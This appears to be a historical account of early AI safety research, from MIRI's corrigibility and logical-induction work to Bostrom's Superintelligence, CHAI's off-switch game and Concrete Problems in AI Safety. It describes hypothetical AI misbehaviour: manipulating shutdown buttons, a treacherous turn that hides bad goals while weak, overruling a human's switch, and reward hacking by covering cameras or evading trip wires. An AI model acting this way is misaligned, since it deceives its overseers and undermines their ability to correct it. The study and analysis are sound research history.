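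The other failure involves a coin toss. The agent receives a utility of 10 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of *N* given no press is 10, and the correction gives the agent the same 10 when the arm presses the button. The agent therefore builds the arm, which raises its expected utility to 10 without making heads more likely. An agent with no access to the button might commit itself to doing something destructive after every disappointment, so that people would shut it down.

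Soares and colleagues thought that treating hypothetical choices differently might solve the coin problem. The machinery problem looked harder, because the agent's indifference depends on full compensation. They left the shutdown problem open and expected the eventual theory of corrigibility to look nothing like their own framework.

### Logical induction

An agent also has to reason about facts that it could work out in principle but has not. Someone with no time to calculate the billionth digit of pi would reasonably put the probability that it is a 5 at one in ten. Standard probability theory does not allow this, because the digit follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and anyone certain of the axioms must put the probability at 0 or 1.

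By early 2016 MIRI had two partial solutions. One kept probabilities consistent with logical relations, so that claims known to exclude each other never had probabilities adding up to more than 1. The other learned from patterns, such as how often each digit had appeared so far. According to Soares, the simple versions of the two were incompatible. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, combined their advantages by treating probabilities as prices.

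*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the work, describes a market in contracts that each pay $1 if a particular mathematical sentence is true. Every day the market sets prices between $0 and $1, and the price of a contract serves as the probability that its sentence is true. A separate program, the deductive process, proves one theorem after another. The traders are also programs, which buy and sell according to the prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process.

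Suppose the market kept pricing claims of the form "the *n*th digit of pi is 5" at 30 cents. A trader could sell these contracts for 30 cents each, never risking too much at once, and pay out $1 on about a tenth of them, for an average profit of 20 cents per contract. Its winnings would grow without limit, so a logical inductor cannot keep making this mistake. Unless some efficient trader can find a pattern in the digits, the prices must approach 10 cents.

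The proof constructs such a market. For any one trader, one can find prices at which that trader makes no trades. The construction combines the traders into a single "supertrader", which includes more of them each day, and sets prices that the supertrader cannot exploit.

Over time, the prices of provable sentences approach $1 and those of disprovable sentences approach $0. The prices become well calibrated, and the market also comes to price sentences about its own prices accurately. The theorem does not guarantee that the prices are sensible on any given day, or that they will become so within a useful time.

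An Open Philanthropy reviewer had made a similar objection to one of the earlier papers. A system with such a guarantee could today be certain of something unproved, as long as it would correct itself with more computing time, but how a particular system behaves now matters for safety. Soares agreed that research on the behaviour of particular systems was worthwhile, but thought machine-learning researchers were already well placed to do it. He saw MIRI's work as using simple mathematical models to fill basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning. When another reviewer complained that such algorithms would take far too long to run, he replied that MIRI was not looking for practical ones. The existing ideal methods of prediction were not computable, so he regarded a computable method as progress. But a logical inductor has only beliefs and no goals, and a good theory of belief could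 help a dangerous agent as much as a safe one.

*Embedded Agency* (2018), by Garrabrant and Abram Demski, brought these separate problems together and stated them more clearly, but offered few new answers. AIXI, the ideal agent that Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had argued about, stands outside its world like someone playing a video game. A real agent is part of the world, too small to hold a complete model of it, and made of parts that it or somebody else could change. The paper describes four problems that follow from this. The first, according to MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), is how to model a world that has no sharp boundary between agent and environment, which includes the problem of logical uncertainty. The others are how to make decisions in such a world, how to build a more capable successor that can be trusted, and how to stop an agent's own parts from working against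 it.

### Open Philanthropy's review

Open Philanthropy, the funder that Karnofsky now directed, found this work hard to judge, and in 2016 it organised a review. It asked MIRI for its best recent results, preferably by newer staff, because it wanted to know what additional researchers would contribute. MIRI sent five results, four on logical uncertainty and one on programs that reason about programs like themselves.

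Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them read each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed the papers. Logical induction was still unpublished and MIRI wanted it kept confidential, so only Christiano and the programme officer Daniel Dewey assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and its relevance to safety.

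The most admired paper, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, dealt with software that installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is sound. Gödel showed that a consistent logical system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so a program cannot simply prove that a successor using the same rules is sound. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a workaround for a limited number of generations, but each additional generation requires a stronger mathematical assumption at the start. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, and noted that nobody had yet tried the method on real self-updating software. One of the advisers found the paper impressive but felt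 "really unexcited about this as safety research", because advanced AI would probably rely on rules of thumb rather than proofs.

The other papers did less well. One reviewer found several problems in a proof about learning from delayed feedback. Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications. Open Philanthropy considered the reviewed work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, about what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. That now looks like the review's most important judgement, since most progress in AI has come from such networks.

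Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, after deciding against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years that would have paid for four to six more researchers. It was unsure of its verdict, and wanted to recognise MIRI's early work on the alignment problem and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. MIRI (2016) said the grant was the largest it had received to date.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017) announced a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years, largely because an anonymous, highly regarded machine-learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very favourably. Open Philanthropy said it would not normally make such a grant on the basis of one review alone. It remained sceptical of the research overall, but now saw a stronger case that the work might prove extremely valuable. In February 2019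 it added $2,652,500 over two years.

### Two explanations for the cool reception

Open Philanthropy partly blamed MIRI's conduct. MIRI's researchers had little contact with universities and, with one exception, very little practical experience of machine learning. Their idiosyncratic and undiplomatic writing had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment in general. An outside reviewer liked the area but not the problems MIRI had chosen, and described its researchers as "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities".

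Soares replied that MIRI chose unusual problems on purpose, because a small group could contribute most where established methods did not fit. He described MIRI's best results as "low-hanging fruit on strange branches" and said the choice of problem depended on mathematical intuitions that he found very hard to explain. Yudkowsky added that the most useful ideas would look obvious afterwards, and that if a MIRI result looked difficult, the researchers were still confused. He counted even the failure of utility indifference as progress, because students who knew about it would not assume that an off switch solves the problem.

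Before the reviews, Soares had also predicted a 60 per cent chance that an outside reviewer would find one of the logical uncertainty papers "meh", and he expected complaints that its purpose was unclear. This was a fair forecast, but it does not help his case much, because MIRI had said that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. The unenthusiastic reviews are therefore weak evidence against the programme and no evidence for it.

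The two sides disagreed more deeply about what safety requires. According to *MIRI update and fundraising case*, MIRI was relatively pessimistic about aligning advanced AI without methods with a firmer theoretical basis than existing machine learning. Soares accepted that the first very capable systems would probably be built without that kind of understanding, but he hoped that basic research could change which systems came first. It did not, and companies have since built very capable neural networks without any such theory. This counts heavily against the programme as a plan, though it leaves open whether Soares was right that such systems are hard to align.

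The shutdown problem attracted wider interest than the work on logic, perhaps because people can understand it without knowing mathematical logic. In 2016 Armstrong and Laurent Orseau adapted indifference to systems that make many decisions in sequence, and philosophers such as Goldstein have since worked on the problem.

### From private research to public campaigning

In May 2016, MIRI announced a second agenda, on the safety of systems built with machine learning. *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* (2017) described further research directions that MIRI would pursue alongside agent foundations, but MIRI said little in public about what they were. In MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), Soares described the aim as "deconfusion", work that lets people think about a subject without talking nonsense, and explained why MIRI would share less of its research. MIRI's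 *2018 in review* (2019) makes clear that the policy of not publishing by default covered its research overall. MIRI adopted the policy partly because it worried that a better understanding of intelligence would help people build more capable AI as well as safer AI. The policy made MIRI's work, which outsiders already found hard to assess, even harder to assess.

In December 2020 Soares reported that the directions begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to make them their main effort. Lack of money was evidently not the main problem. *MIRI 2020 updates and strategy* (2020), which quotes Soares's statement, says that MIRI's finances were good enough to skip a winter fundraiser and gives a projected budget of $6.4 million to $7.4 million for the year, compared with about $2 million in 2016. Soares's verdict did not cover agent foundations,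 on which a few researchers continued to publish. But because most of the newer work was private, outsiders could not tell what had been tried or learn much from its failure.

By 2024 MIRI's leaders thought it very unlikely that technical research would succeed in time, and gave priority to influencing governments and the public. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* (2024) welcomed the change, but wondered whether staff recruited for technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment could adapt to policy and outreach work. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that governments should agree to stop anyone from building one.

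## "Superintelligence", the Puerto Rico conference and the first grants

MIRI worked outside the universities. Between 2005 and 2016, the concerns behind its research gained academic standing through work at universities, which began with a three-year project at Oxford and led to a computer science centre at the University of California, Berkeley.

### An institute at Oxford

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 with money from James Martin, a technology author who also funded the Oxford school it belonged to. Anders Sandberg, who was on the institute's staff for many years, wrote its history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) and warns readers that his account is not unbiased. He thinks the most surprising thing about the institute is that it ever started. Academic funders prefer subjects with prestige, a track record and a home discipline, and the institute's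 subject had none of these.

For the first few years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They needed papers that other academics would recognise, so they spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement, which a European Union grant funded. In under two years they produced 40 journal papers. Sandberg admits that some of this work served mainly to pay the bills, but it also made them respectable enough to hold conferences on stranger subjects. Yudkowsky spoke at their 2008 conference on global catastrophes. Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind, spoke at their first conference on AI in January 2011. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave the main address at another in 2013.

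By then AI had become one of the institute's main subjects. It hired Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to do technical safety research, and Drexler joined in 2011. Many AI researchers doubted that AI safety involved any real science, and the institute's staff responded by publishing at AI conferences. Sandberg also credits the institute with a freedom rare in universities. It held few planning meetings and tolerated eccentrics. It hired people on contracts of two or three years and offered to extend only about 30 per cent of them.

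Being part of the university also made the institute's work harder. The Faculty of Philosophy made it almost impossible to appoint senior people from other disciplines. Getting one small grant into the institute's account took reading and writing 308 emails, even after both the funder and the university had approved it, and an administrator named this amount of work "the Oxford". In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the faculty's history, but much of it remained unspent because the faculty restricted hiring. The institute had about 40 staff at its peak, shortly before the pandemic. In 2020 the faculty stopped the institute from hiring or raising money, and in late 2023 it announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

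The institute blamed its closure on "administrative headwinds" in a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*. Oxford said little more than that it had decided on closure after one of its regular reviews of how it organises research. Sandberg partly blames the institute itself for neglecting university politics and several times misjudging how other parts of the university would take its messages. Some outsiders were glad to see it close. Biopolitical Times' *End of the Future of Humanity* describes the ideas it promoted, including longtermism and human genetic enhancement, as "an interlocking bouquet of pernicious ideologies". Its AI policy research continued at the independent Centre for the Governance of AI, which the team responsible had formed in 2021 when it left the university to escape the faculty's rules.

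### What the book added

In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk in general. The chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in 2014. Most of its premises, including the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, were familiar from earlier work by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Omohundro. But the earlier arguments were scattered across conference papers, mailing lists and a long series of blog posts. Bostrom organized them, named the parts that had no names, and examined the objections in a form that academics could cite.

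He also made some of the arguments more exact. Good had predicted an intelligence explosion without saying how quickly it would happen. Bostrom expressed the speed as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. The effort grows slowly while people do the work, but once the system does most of it, the effort grows with the system's ability. If recalcitrance then stays constant, ability grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to ability, it offsets the growing effort, and ability grows by the same amount each year. The formula helps identify what people disagree about when they disagree about the speed of progress, but it does not settle the question, since nobody knew how to measure either quantity.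 Bostrom's own view that a slow rise was less likely rested on informal judgement.

Bostrom's idea of a "treacherous turn" is an answer to those who expect people to learn from the mild failures of weaker systems. If a machine has a goal its builders would not approve of, and understands that they will alter it or switch it off if they find out, its best plan while it is weak is to behave well. It would pass the same tests as a machine with good goals, so the builders could not tell which kind they had, even from a long record of good behaviour. The argument applies only to machines that understand their situation and plan ahead, and people might still catch less capable ones attempting deception clumsily.

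The book then divides the possible safeguards into those that limit what a machine can do, such as confinement or the kind of tripwires Tallinn had hoped for, and those that shape its goals. Bostrom regarded the limits as temporary, because a useful machine has to affect the world somehow. He devoted much of the book to how to give a machine good values, and there he relied heavily on Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition.

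### How readers took it

*Superintelligence* became a New York Times bestseller, and Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it. Its success also brought the Oxford institute more money. Burden and colleagues think the publicity may have contributed to the later growth in research and funding. This is hard to establish because neural networks were improving quickly in the same years, which would have drawn attention to AI anyway.

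Many AI researchers thought the book was about a problem that did not yet exist. Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google's deep learning project, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society. Nearly all who replied thought that superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never come. Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, answered that most respondents had chosen "more than 25 years", which is compatible with Bostrom's argument. The book gives no date and is mostly about what would happen if people built such a machine. Ng's comparison is a better objection to spending money early than to Bostrom's argument, since it would be reasonable to wait if nothing useful could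 be done yet.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected to the argument itself in a review. He doubted that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could have more of, or that more of it would bring almost unlimited power. He also thought that giving a machine acceptable ethics was easier than Bostrom supposed. He suggested that its makers could name some admirable people, now dead, and tell the machine to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. A machine clever enough to be dangerous could read their biographies and work out what they would have disapproved of.

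Bostrom's supporters could reply that this confuses knowing what people disapprove of with wanting to avoid it, and that Davis had not explained how to make the machine follow the instruction. But Davis had found a weakness in many of the older examples, in which a brilliant machine takes a badly worded order literally. Later language models proved good at working out what people mean, so his proposal looks less naive than it did in 2015, though making sure that a model acts on what it understands is still the harder part.

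### A panel and a conference

AI researchers had already considered these questions together. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the AAAI, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he co-chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Its members met in 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had agreed on rules for genetic engineering in 1975. They were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of machines on a large scale, but thought it worth studying how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. The panel had no money to fund such research, and little followed directly, although Horvitz later started a long-running study of AI's effects at Stanford.

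The Future of Life Institute, a Boston charity founded in 2014 by Tallinn, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology physicist Max Tegmark and others, tried again with a different mix of people. It held a conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The programme, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), lists Horvitz, Selman, Russell, Google's research director Peter Norvig and all three founders of DeepMind among the organisers. The caption to the group photograph names 79 people. Those attending included Bostrom, Vinge, Yudkowsky, Soares and Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher on neural networks.

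The organisers kept journalists out, barred participants from repeating a speaker's remarks without permission, and did not announce the meeting until it was over. This made it easier for people from companies to discuss dangers without being quoted in the press, but it also means that outsiders know the programme and the slides better than the arguments. Each three-hour session began with a few talks of about 20 minutes, followed by a panel discussion. Participants spent the early afternoons in small groups on the beach. The first day dealt mostly with jobs and the economy, and the last morning with law and ethics. The organisers left the most contentious subject, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", until late on the second day. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave the talks on it, and Yudkowsky and Vinge sat on the panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind.

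After the conference, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The signatories included the founders of DeepMind and leading researchers from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. They had to agree only that AI was becoming powerful and that research should help people gain its benefits and avoid its pitfalls, not that superintelligence was near or would be dangerous by default. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence that AI researchers had accepted Bostrom's argument, but they did make it easier for computer scientists to say that safety was part of their job.

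A longer document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, came with the letter. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote it with comments from people at the conference. It starts with the effects of AI on jobs and law, and then divides the technical work into four areas, which a driverless car can illustrate:

| Area | What researchers should find out | In a driverless car |
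|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the system meet its specification? | Prove that it always brakes when its sensors report an obstacle |
| Validity | Is the specification what people want? | Check that stopping for every plastic bag does not cause crashes |
| Security | Can outsiders manipulate it? | Stop a hacker from taking over the steering |
| Control | Can people correct it once it is running? | Let a passenger stop it safely |

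Most of this was familiar to engineers, who already verified and secured ordinary software. The document also covers what each area would require of much more capable machines, which brings in corrigibility and the rest of MIRI's questions. A researcher who considered an intelligence explosion absurd could therefore work on one part of the list and still accept that the other parts belonged to the same subject. The document quotes the AAAI panel, including its scepticism, in support of further research.

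The conference achieved more than the panel partly because AI had changed. Neural networks had been winning image recognition contests since 2012, and Google had bought DeepMind in 2014. The conference also brought AI researchers together with people who worried about AI and donors who could pay for research, while the panel had consisted only of AI researchers judging a worry that came mostly from outside their profession.

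### The grants of 2015

Shortly after the conference, Musk promised the Future of Life Institute $10 million. In *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, Kumar (2015) attributes the gift to the agreement revealed by the letter and quotes Musk: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". The letter cannot have been his only reason, since he had publicly warned about AI the previous summer while recommending Bostrom's book.

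The institute asked for proposals at short notice and expected few. Tegmark's *AI grant results* (2015) reported about 300 applications, requesting about $100 million in total. Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals, and on 1 July the institute announced 37 awards. It planned to spend about $7 million, including $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy, and to keep $4 million of Musk's money for later. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later gave the figure as $6.5 million. Open Philanthropy regarded the call as the first explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety.

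The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a centre on AI strategy run jointly by Oxford and Cambridge. He said in the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* that the money would help create the world's largest group of computer scientists, mathematicians, philosophers and policy analysts working on the subject. The centre opened in 2016, and a year later Dafoe came to Oxford to start the team that became the Centre for the Governance of AI.

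Most of the other awards were small. Katja Grace received $49,310 for AI Impacts, a project to study when human-level AI might arrive and whether progress would come in jumps. She estimated in *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) that this and a smaller grant from the Oxford institute would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016. She later led a much-cited survey of AI researchers, published in 2017. Respondents expected human-level AI within a few decades and gave a small but real probability to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. The survey gave later writers a better source on researchers' beliefs than Etzioni's short poll, though Sandberg thinks there is good reason to doubt such forecasts, even from experts.

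Owain Evans, then at the Oxford institute, wanted AI systems to learn what people value by watching what they choose. The usual methods assumed that people always choose the best means to their ends. Suppose a woman buys a doughnut whenever she walks past a shop, but often takes a longer way home to avoid it. A program that assumes she is rational cannot easily explain both habits and may infer that she likes both doughnuts and long walks, while one that allows for temptation can infer that she would rather not eat the doughnuts. Evans and his colleagues wrote programs of the second kind, and in 2017 they published an online textbook on the method. By 2025 he was directing Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley. His recent papers included *Emergent Misalignment*, on how training a language model to misbehave at one narrow task can make it misbehave in general.

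Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, proposed a system that would do what a human operator would have done if asked, without having to ask every time. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* includes his account of two difficulties, that the system might predict the operator wrongly and that the operator might have to judge matters too complicated to understand unaided. Christiano kept working on both, and two years later led experiments in which people trained a system by comparing samples of its behaviour.

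Thomas Dietterich, the AAAI's president, received $200,000 to study how a system can detect something its designers never anticipated, and then act cautiously or ask for help. Percy Liang of Stanford received a grant to study systems that meet conditions unlike those of their training. This first grant led to a longer programme in 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave $1,337,600 over four years to support his safety work with three graduate students.

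Open Philanthropy reported in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) that, after a year and a half, the programme's grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers and the researchers had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Dewey, who had helped to run the programme and now worked for Open Philanthropy, thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. He thought nine more were good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. He had little confidence in these judgements because nobody had examined the projects in depth.

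The staff also had doubts. Eight grants had gone to people or organisations in the effective altruism movement (whose members use evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good) who would probably have done similar work anyway. Many of the projects had about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost. The staff had also become more worried that applicants would relabel research they already planned to do as safety research. That risk is hard to avoid when a funder wants established scientists to enter a new subject, because their standing comes from the work they already do.

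The number of papers and workshops is therefore a poor measure of how much new safety research the money bought. There is better evidence that the letter and the grants made the subject respectable. An official at the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic research, contacted Russell partly because of the letter, and Russell persuaded the foundation to include similar language in one of its calls for proposals.

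### A machine that does not know what people want

In 2016 Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 over five years to launch it, hoping that an academic centre would establish AI safety as a field and make it easier for researchers to enter. Unlike Bostrom's institute, which was part of a philosophy faculty, the centre was in one of the world's leading computer science departments, where students could write a doctorate on safety without leaving computer science.

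Russell thought that AI researchers had the wrong idea of a good machine. They gave it a fixed objective and made it as good as possible at achieving it, so any mistake in the objective became more harmful as the machine improved. Wiener had warned of this in 1960. Russell proposed building a machine whose only objective is to satisfy people's preferences, and which starts out uncertain what those preferences are.

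He and three Berkeley colleagues, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, gave the idea a mathematical form in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error how to obtain a high reward, which is a number that the programmer has defined. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that would explain someone's behaviour. If a robot adopted that reward as its own, then after watching its owner drink coffee every morning it would try to get coffee for itself. In the cooperative version, a person and a robot play a game in which both receive the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences. Only the person knows these preferences, so the robot has to learn about them from what the person does.

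In an example from Russell's later book *Human Compatible* (2019), Harriet makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. Her robot watches, and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth *θ* dollars to her and a staple 1 − *θ*, but the robot does not know *θ*. If *θ* is 0.52 and Harriet is working alone, she should make two paperclips, worth $1.04, rather than one of each, worth $1. But if the robot sees her make two paperclips, it infers that she much prefers them and makes 90 more, for a total of $47.84. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of $51, so she does better by giving up four cents to inform the robot.

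Earlier methods had treated the person as an expert who acts as though nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues proved that this is not always the best approach for the pair. A person who knows the robot is learning should sometimes teach, and a robot that knows this should interpret her actions as lessons.

The same four researchers applied the idea to MIRI's shutdown problem in *The Off-Switch Game*. Imagine that a robot has a plan that it believes has a 60 per cent chance of gaining Harriet 10 and a 40 per cent chance of losing her 10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is zero. If it tells her the plan and lets her control the switch, she will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot leaves the switch alone because she knows whether the plan is good and it does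 not. Armstrong's method made the machine indifferent to the switch, whereas this robot has a reason to keep it working.

In this example, the robot has this reason to defer only while Harriet is less likely to be mistaken than it is. Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. Leaving the decision to her is then worth 6 − 10*e*, which is better than going ahead only if *e* is below 0.4. If the robot becomes 95 per cent sure that the plan is good, going ahead is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so it will overrule her if she is wrong more than 5 per cent of the time.

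That would be acceptable if the robot's confidence were always justified. But the robot learns Harriet's preferences from her behaviour, which requires a correct theory of how her behaviour reflects them. If the theory leaves out temptation, as in the case of the doughnuts, more observation will make the robot more certain of a false conclusion and so give it less reason to let her correct it. Soares and colleagues had made a similar objection in 2015, using the example of the machine that drugs people. Russell's proposal therefore does not guarantee that people can switch a machine off. It shifts much of the difficulty to how a machine should learn from people who make mistakes, which computer scientists could study by experiment.

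## "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", 2016

In June 2016, six researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of safety problems that computer scientists could study by experiment on the kinds of systems they were already building. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, Paul Christiano at Berkeley, and John Schulman at OpenAI, an AI laboratory founded the previous December. The paper reviews earlier work under five headings and suggests what to try next, but reports no new results.

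### How the paper came about

Amodei's interest in safety began with ordinary faults in machine learning systems. He had a doctorate in physics and had helped lead the development of the speech recogniser Deep Speech 2 (80,000 Hours, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, 2017). In a podcast interview for the Future of Life Institute, he recalled that a recogniser trained on clear recordings of unaccented Americans did very well on similar speech but terribly on accents or background noise (Conn, *Transcript*, 2016). His concern grew while he worked at Google, whose photo software had labelled black people as gorillas. He then became interested in reinforcement learning, which engineers use for robots and other machines that act directly on the world, where mistakes can do more damage.

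When he looked for research on these failures, he found a fair amount, but it was scattered among specialists who rarely cited one another, and much of it predated the recent advances in neural networks. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but he believed that machine-learning researchers should for now stick to systems that people were building or soon would be. He wanted the paper to fill the gap between these two bodies of work. Olah gave a similar reason when he announced the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), where he called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

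The group was closer to the older safety community than this suggests. One of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants supported Christiano's work, and informal essays by him and one other member of the group inspired parts of the paper. Shane Legg, Peter Norvig and Ilya Sutskever, who were all involved in the Puerto Rico conference, gave detailed comments. Open Philanthropy said it was very excited about the paper and recommended it as a guide to the research it most wanted to fund. Its opinion was hardly independent, since it disclosed that four of the six authors were its friends and technical advisers.

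### Why they called them accidents

Amodei and his co-authors defined an accident as a case in which a designer had an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. The definition excludes deliberate misuse, unfairness, loss of privacy and unemployment, which the paper lists as separate subjects that also deserve work.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines accidents broadly enough to include those caused by superintelligence, so Bostrom's paperclip machine would count as a very large accident. But Amodei and colleagues thought the subject could be discussed without such extreme cases, and that using them led to imprecise speculation. They cited critics who had made this complaint, including Ernest Davis in his review of Bostrom's book. Engineers in every field already try to prevent accidents, so a reader could accept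 the whole paper without any opinion on when, or whether, machines would surpass people.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" groups its five problems by where the design went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, which leads to side effects and reward hacking. The objective may be right but impractical to check often, which makes oversight difficult. Or the system may have the right objective but still do harm, while exploring or when conditions change, because it has not learned enough. The paper illustrates all five problems with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

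### The wrong objective

Negative side effects happen when an objective covers only one part of the world and gives no weight to the rest. If a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in its path, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but cannot list everything else the robot might break.

One remedy in the paper is a general penalty for changing the environment. The designer must then define what counts as a change. If the robot is penalized for any difference from how the room looked at the start, it has a reason to stop people from moving their own chairs. The penalty could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot halfway through carrying something heavy.

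The size of the penalty matters too. In an invented example, moving the box earns 10 points and walking round the vase loses 1. Moving the box changes the room by 4 units, and breaking the vase changes it by another 3. If the penalty is *λ* per unit, the direct route scores 10 − 7*λ*, the detour scores 9 − 4*λ*, and standing still scores 0. The robot takes the detour only if *λ* is between 1/3 and 2.25. With a smaller penalty it breaks the vase, and with a larger one it leaves the box where it is. The paper suggests testing whether a robot can learn to avoid obstacles without being told to, using a simple simulated room with a block to move and many vases, rearranged each time.

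Reward hacking means obtaining a high reward in a way that satisfies the letter of the objective but defeats its purpose. Suppose the robot works for 100 minutes and earns one point for every minute in which its camera shows no mess. (These figures are also invented, since the paper gives none.) Cleaning the office takes 40 minutes and leaves time to earn 60 points, while covering the camera takes one minute and leaves time to earn 99. If the robot learns by trial and error and ever covers its camera, it will learn to do so every day, because its reward does not distinguish a clean office from a covered camera.

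Limiting the total reward to 60 would not help, since cleaning and covering the camera would then pay the same. Another of the paper's remedies is to combine several measures. The designer might put a second camera on the ceiling, out of the robot's reach, and award a point only when neither camera shows a mess. But the robot could also sweep everything under a rug, which takes 10 minutes:

| What the robot does | Points with one camera | Points with two cameras |
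|---|---|---|
| Cleans the office | 60 | 60 |
| Covers its own camera | 99 | 0 |
| Sweeps the mess under a rug | 90 | 90 |

The second camera makes covering the first one pointless, but neither camera shows the dirt under the rug. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that some tricks will defeat all the measures at once. Somebody could look under the rug, but if that happens on only one day in ten, the penalty for hidden dirt has to exceed 300 points before honest cleaning scores higher. At exactly 300 points, hiding dirt averages 90 − 0.1 × 300 = 60 points, the same as honest cleaning.

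"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that reward hacking has general causes beyond the mistakes of individual designers. A robot can observe its goal only through imperfect sensors. A measure that usually tracks success may also stop doing so once a system tries hard to increase it, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. For example, a robot rewarded for using up bleach, because bleach use normally goes with clean floors, might pour the bleach down the drain. And because a reward has to be computed by a physical device, such as a sensor or a chip, a capable enough system could tamper with the device, or with the person who gives the reward. Some real cases of reward hacking were already known. In one, an automated search for a circuit that could keep time produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer.

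The paper proposes studying the problem by building simulated worlds in which a system can distort its own perception, as the robot does with its camera, and looking for learning methods that still pursue the external goal. It also suggests trip wires, which Tallinn had raised in 2011. Designers would deliberately leave a loophole open and stop any system that used it. The paper warns that a sufficiently capable system might recognise the trap and cheat somewhere else.

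### Oversight, exploration and unfamiliar conditions

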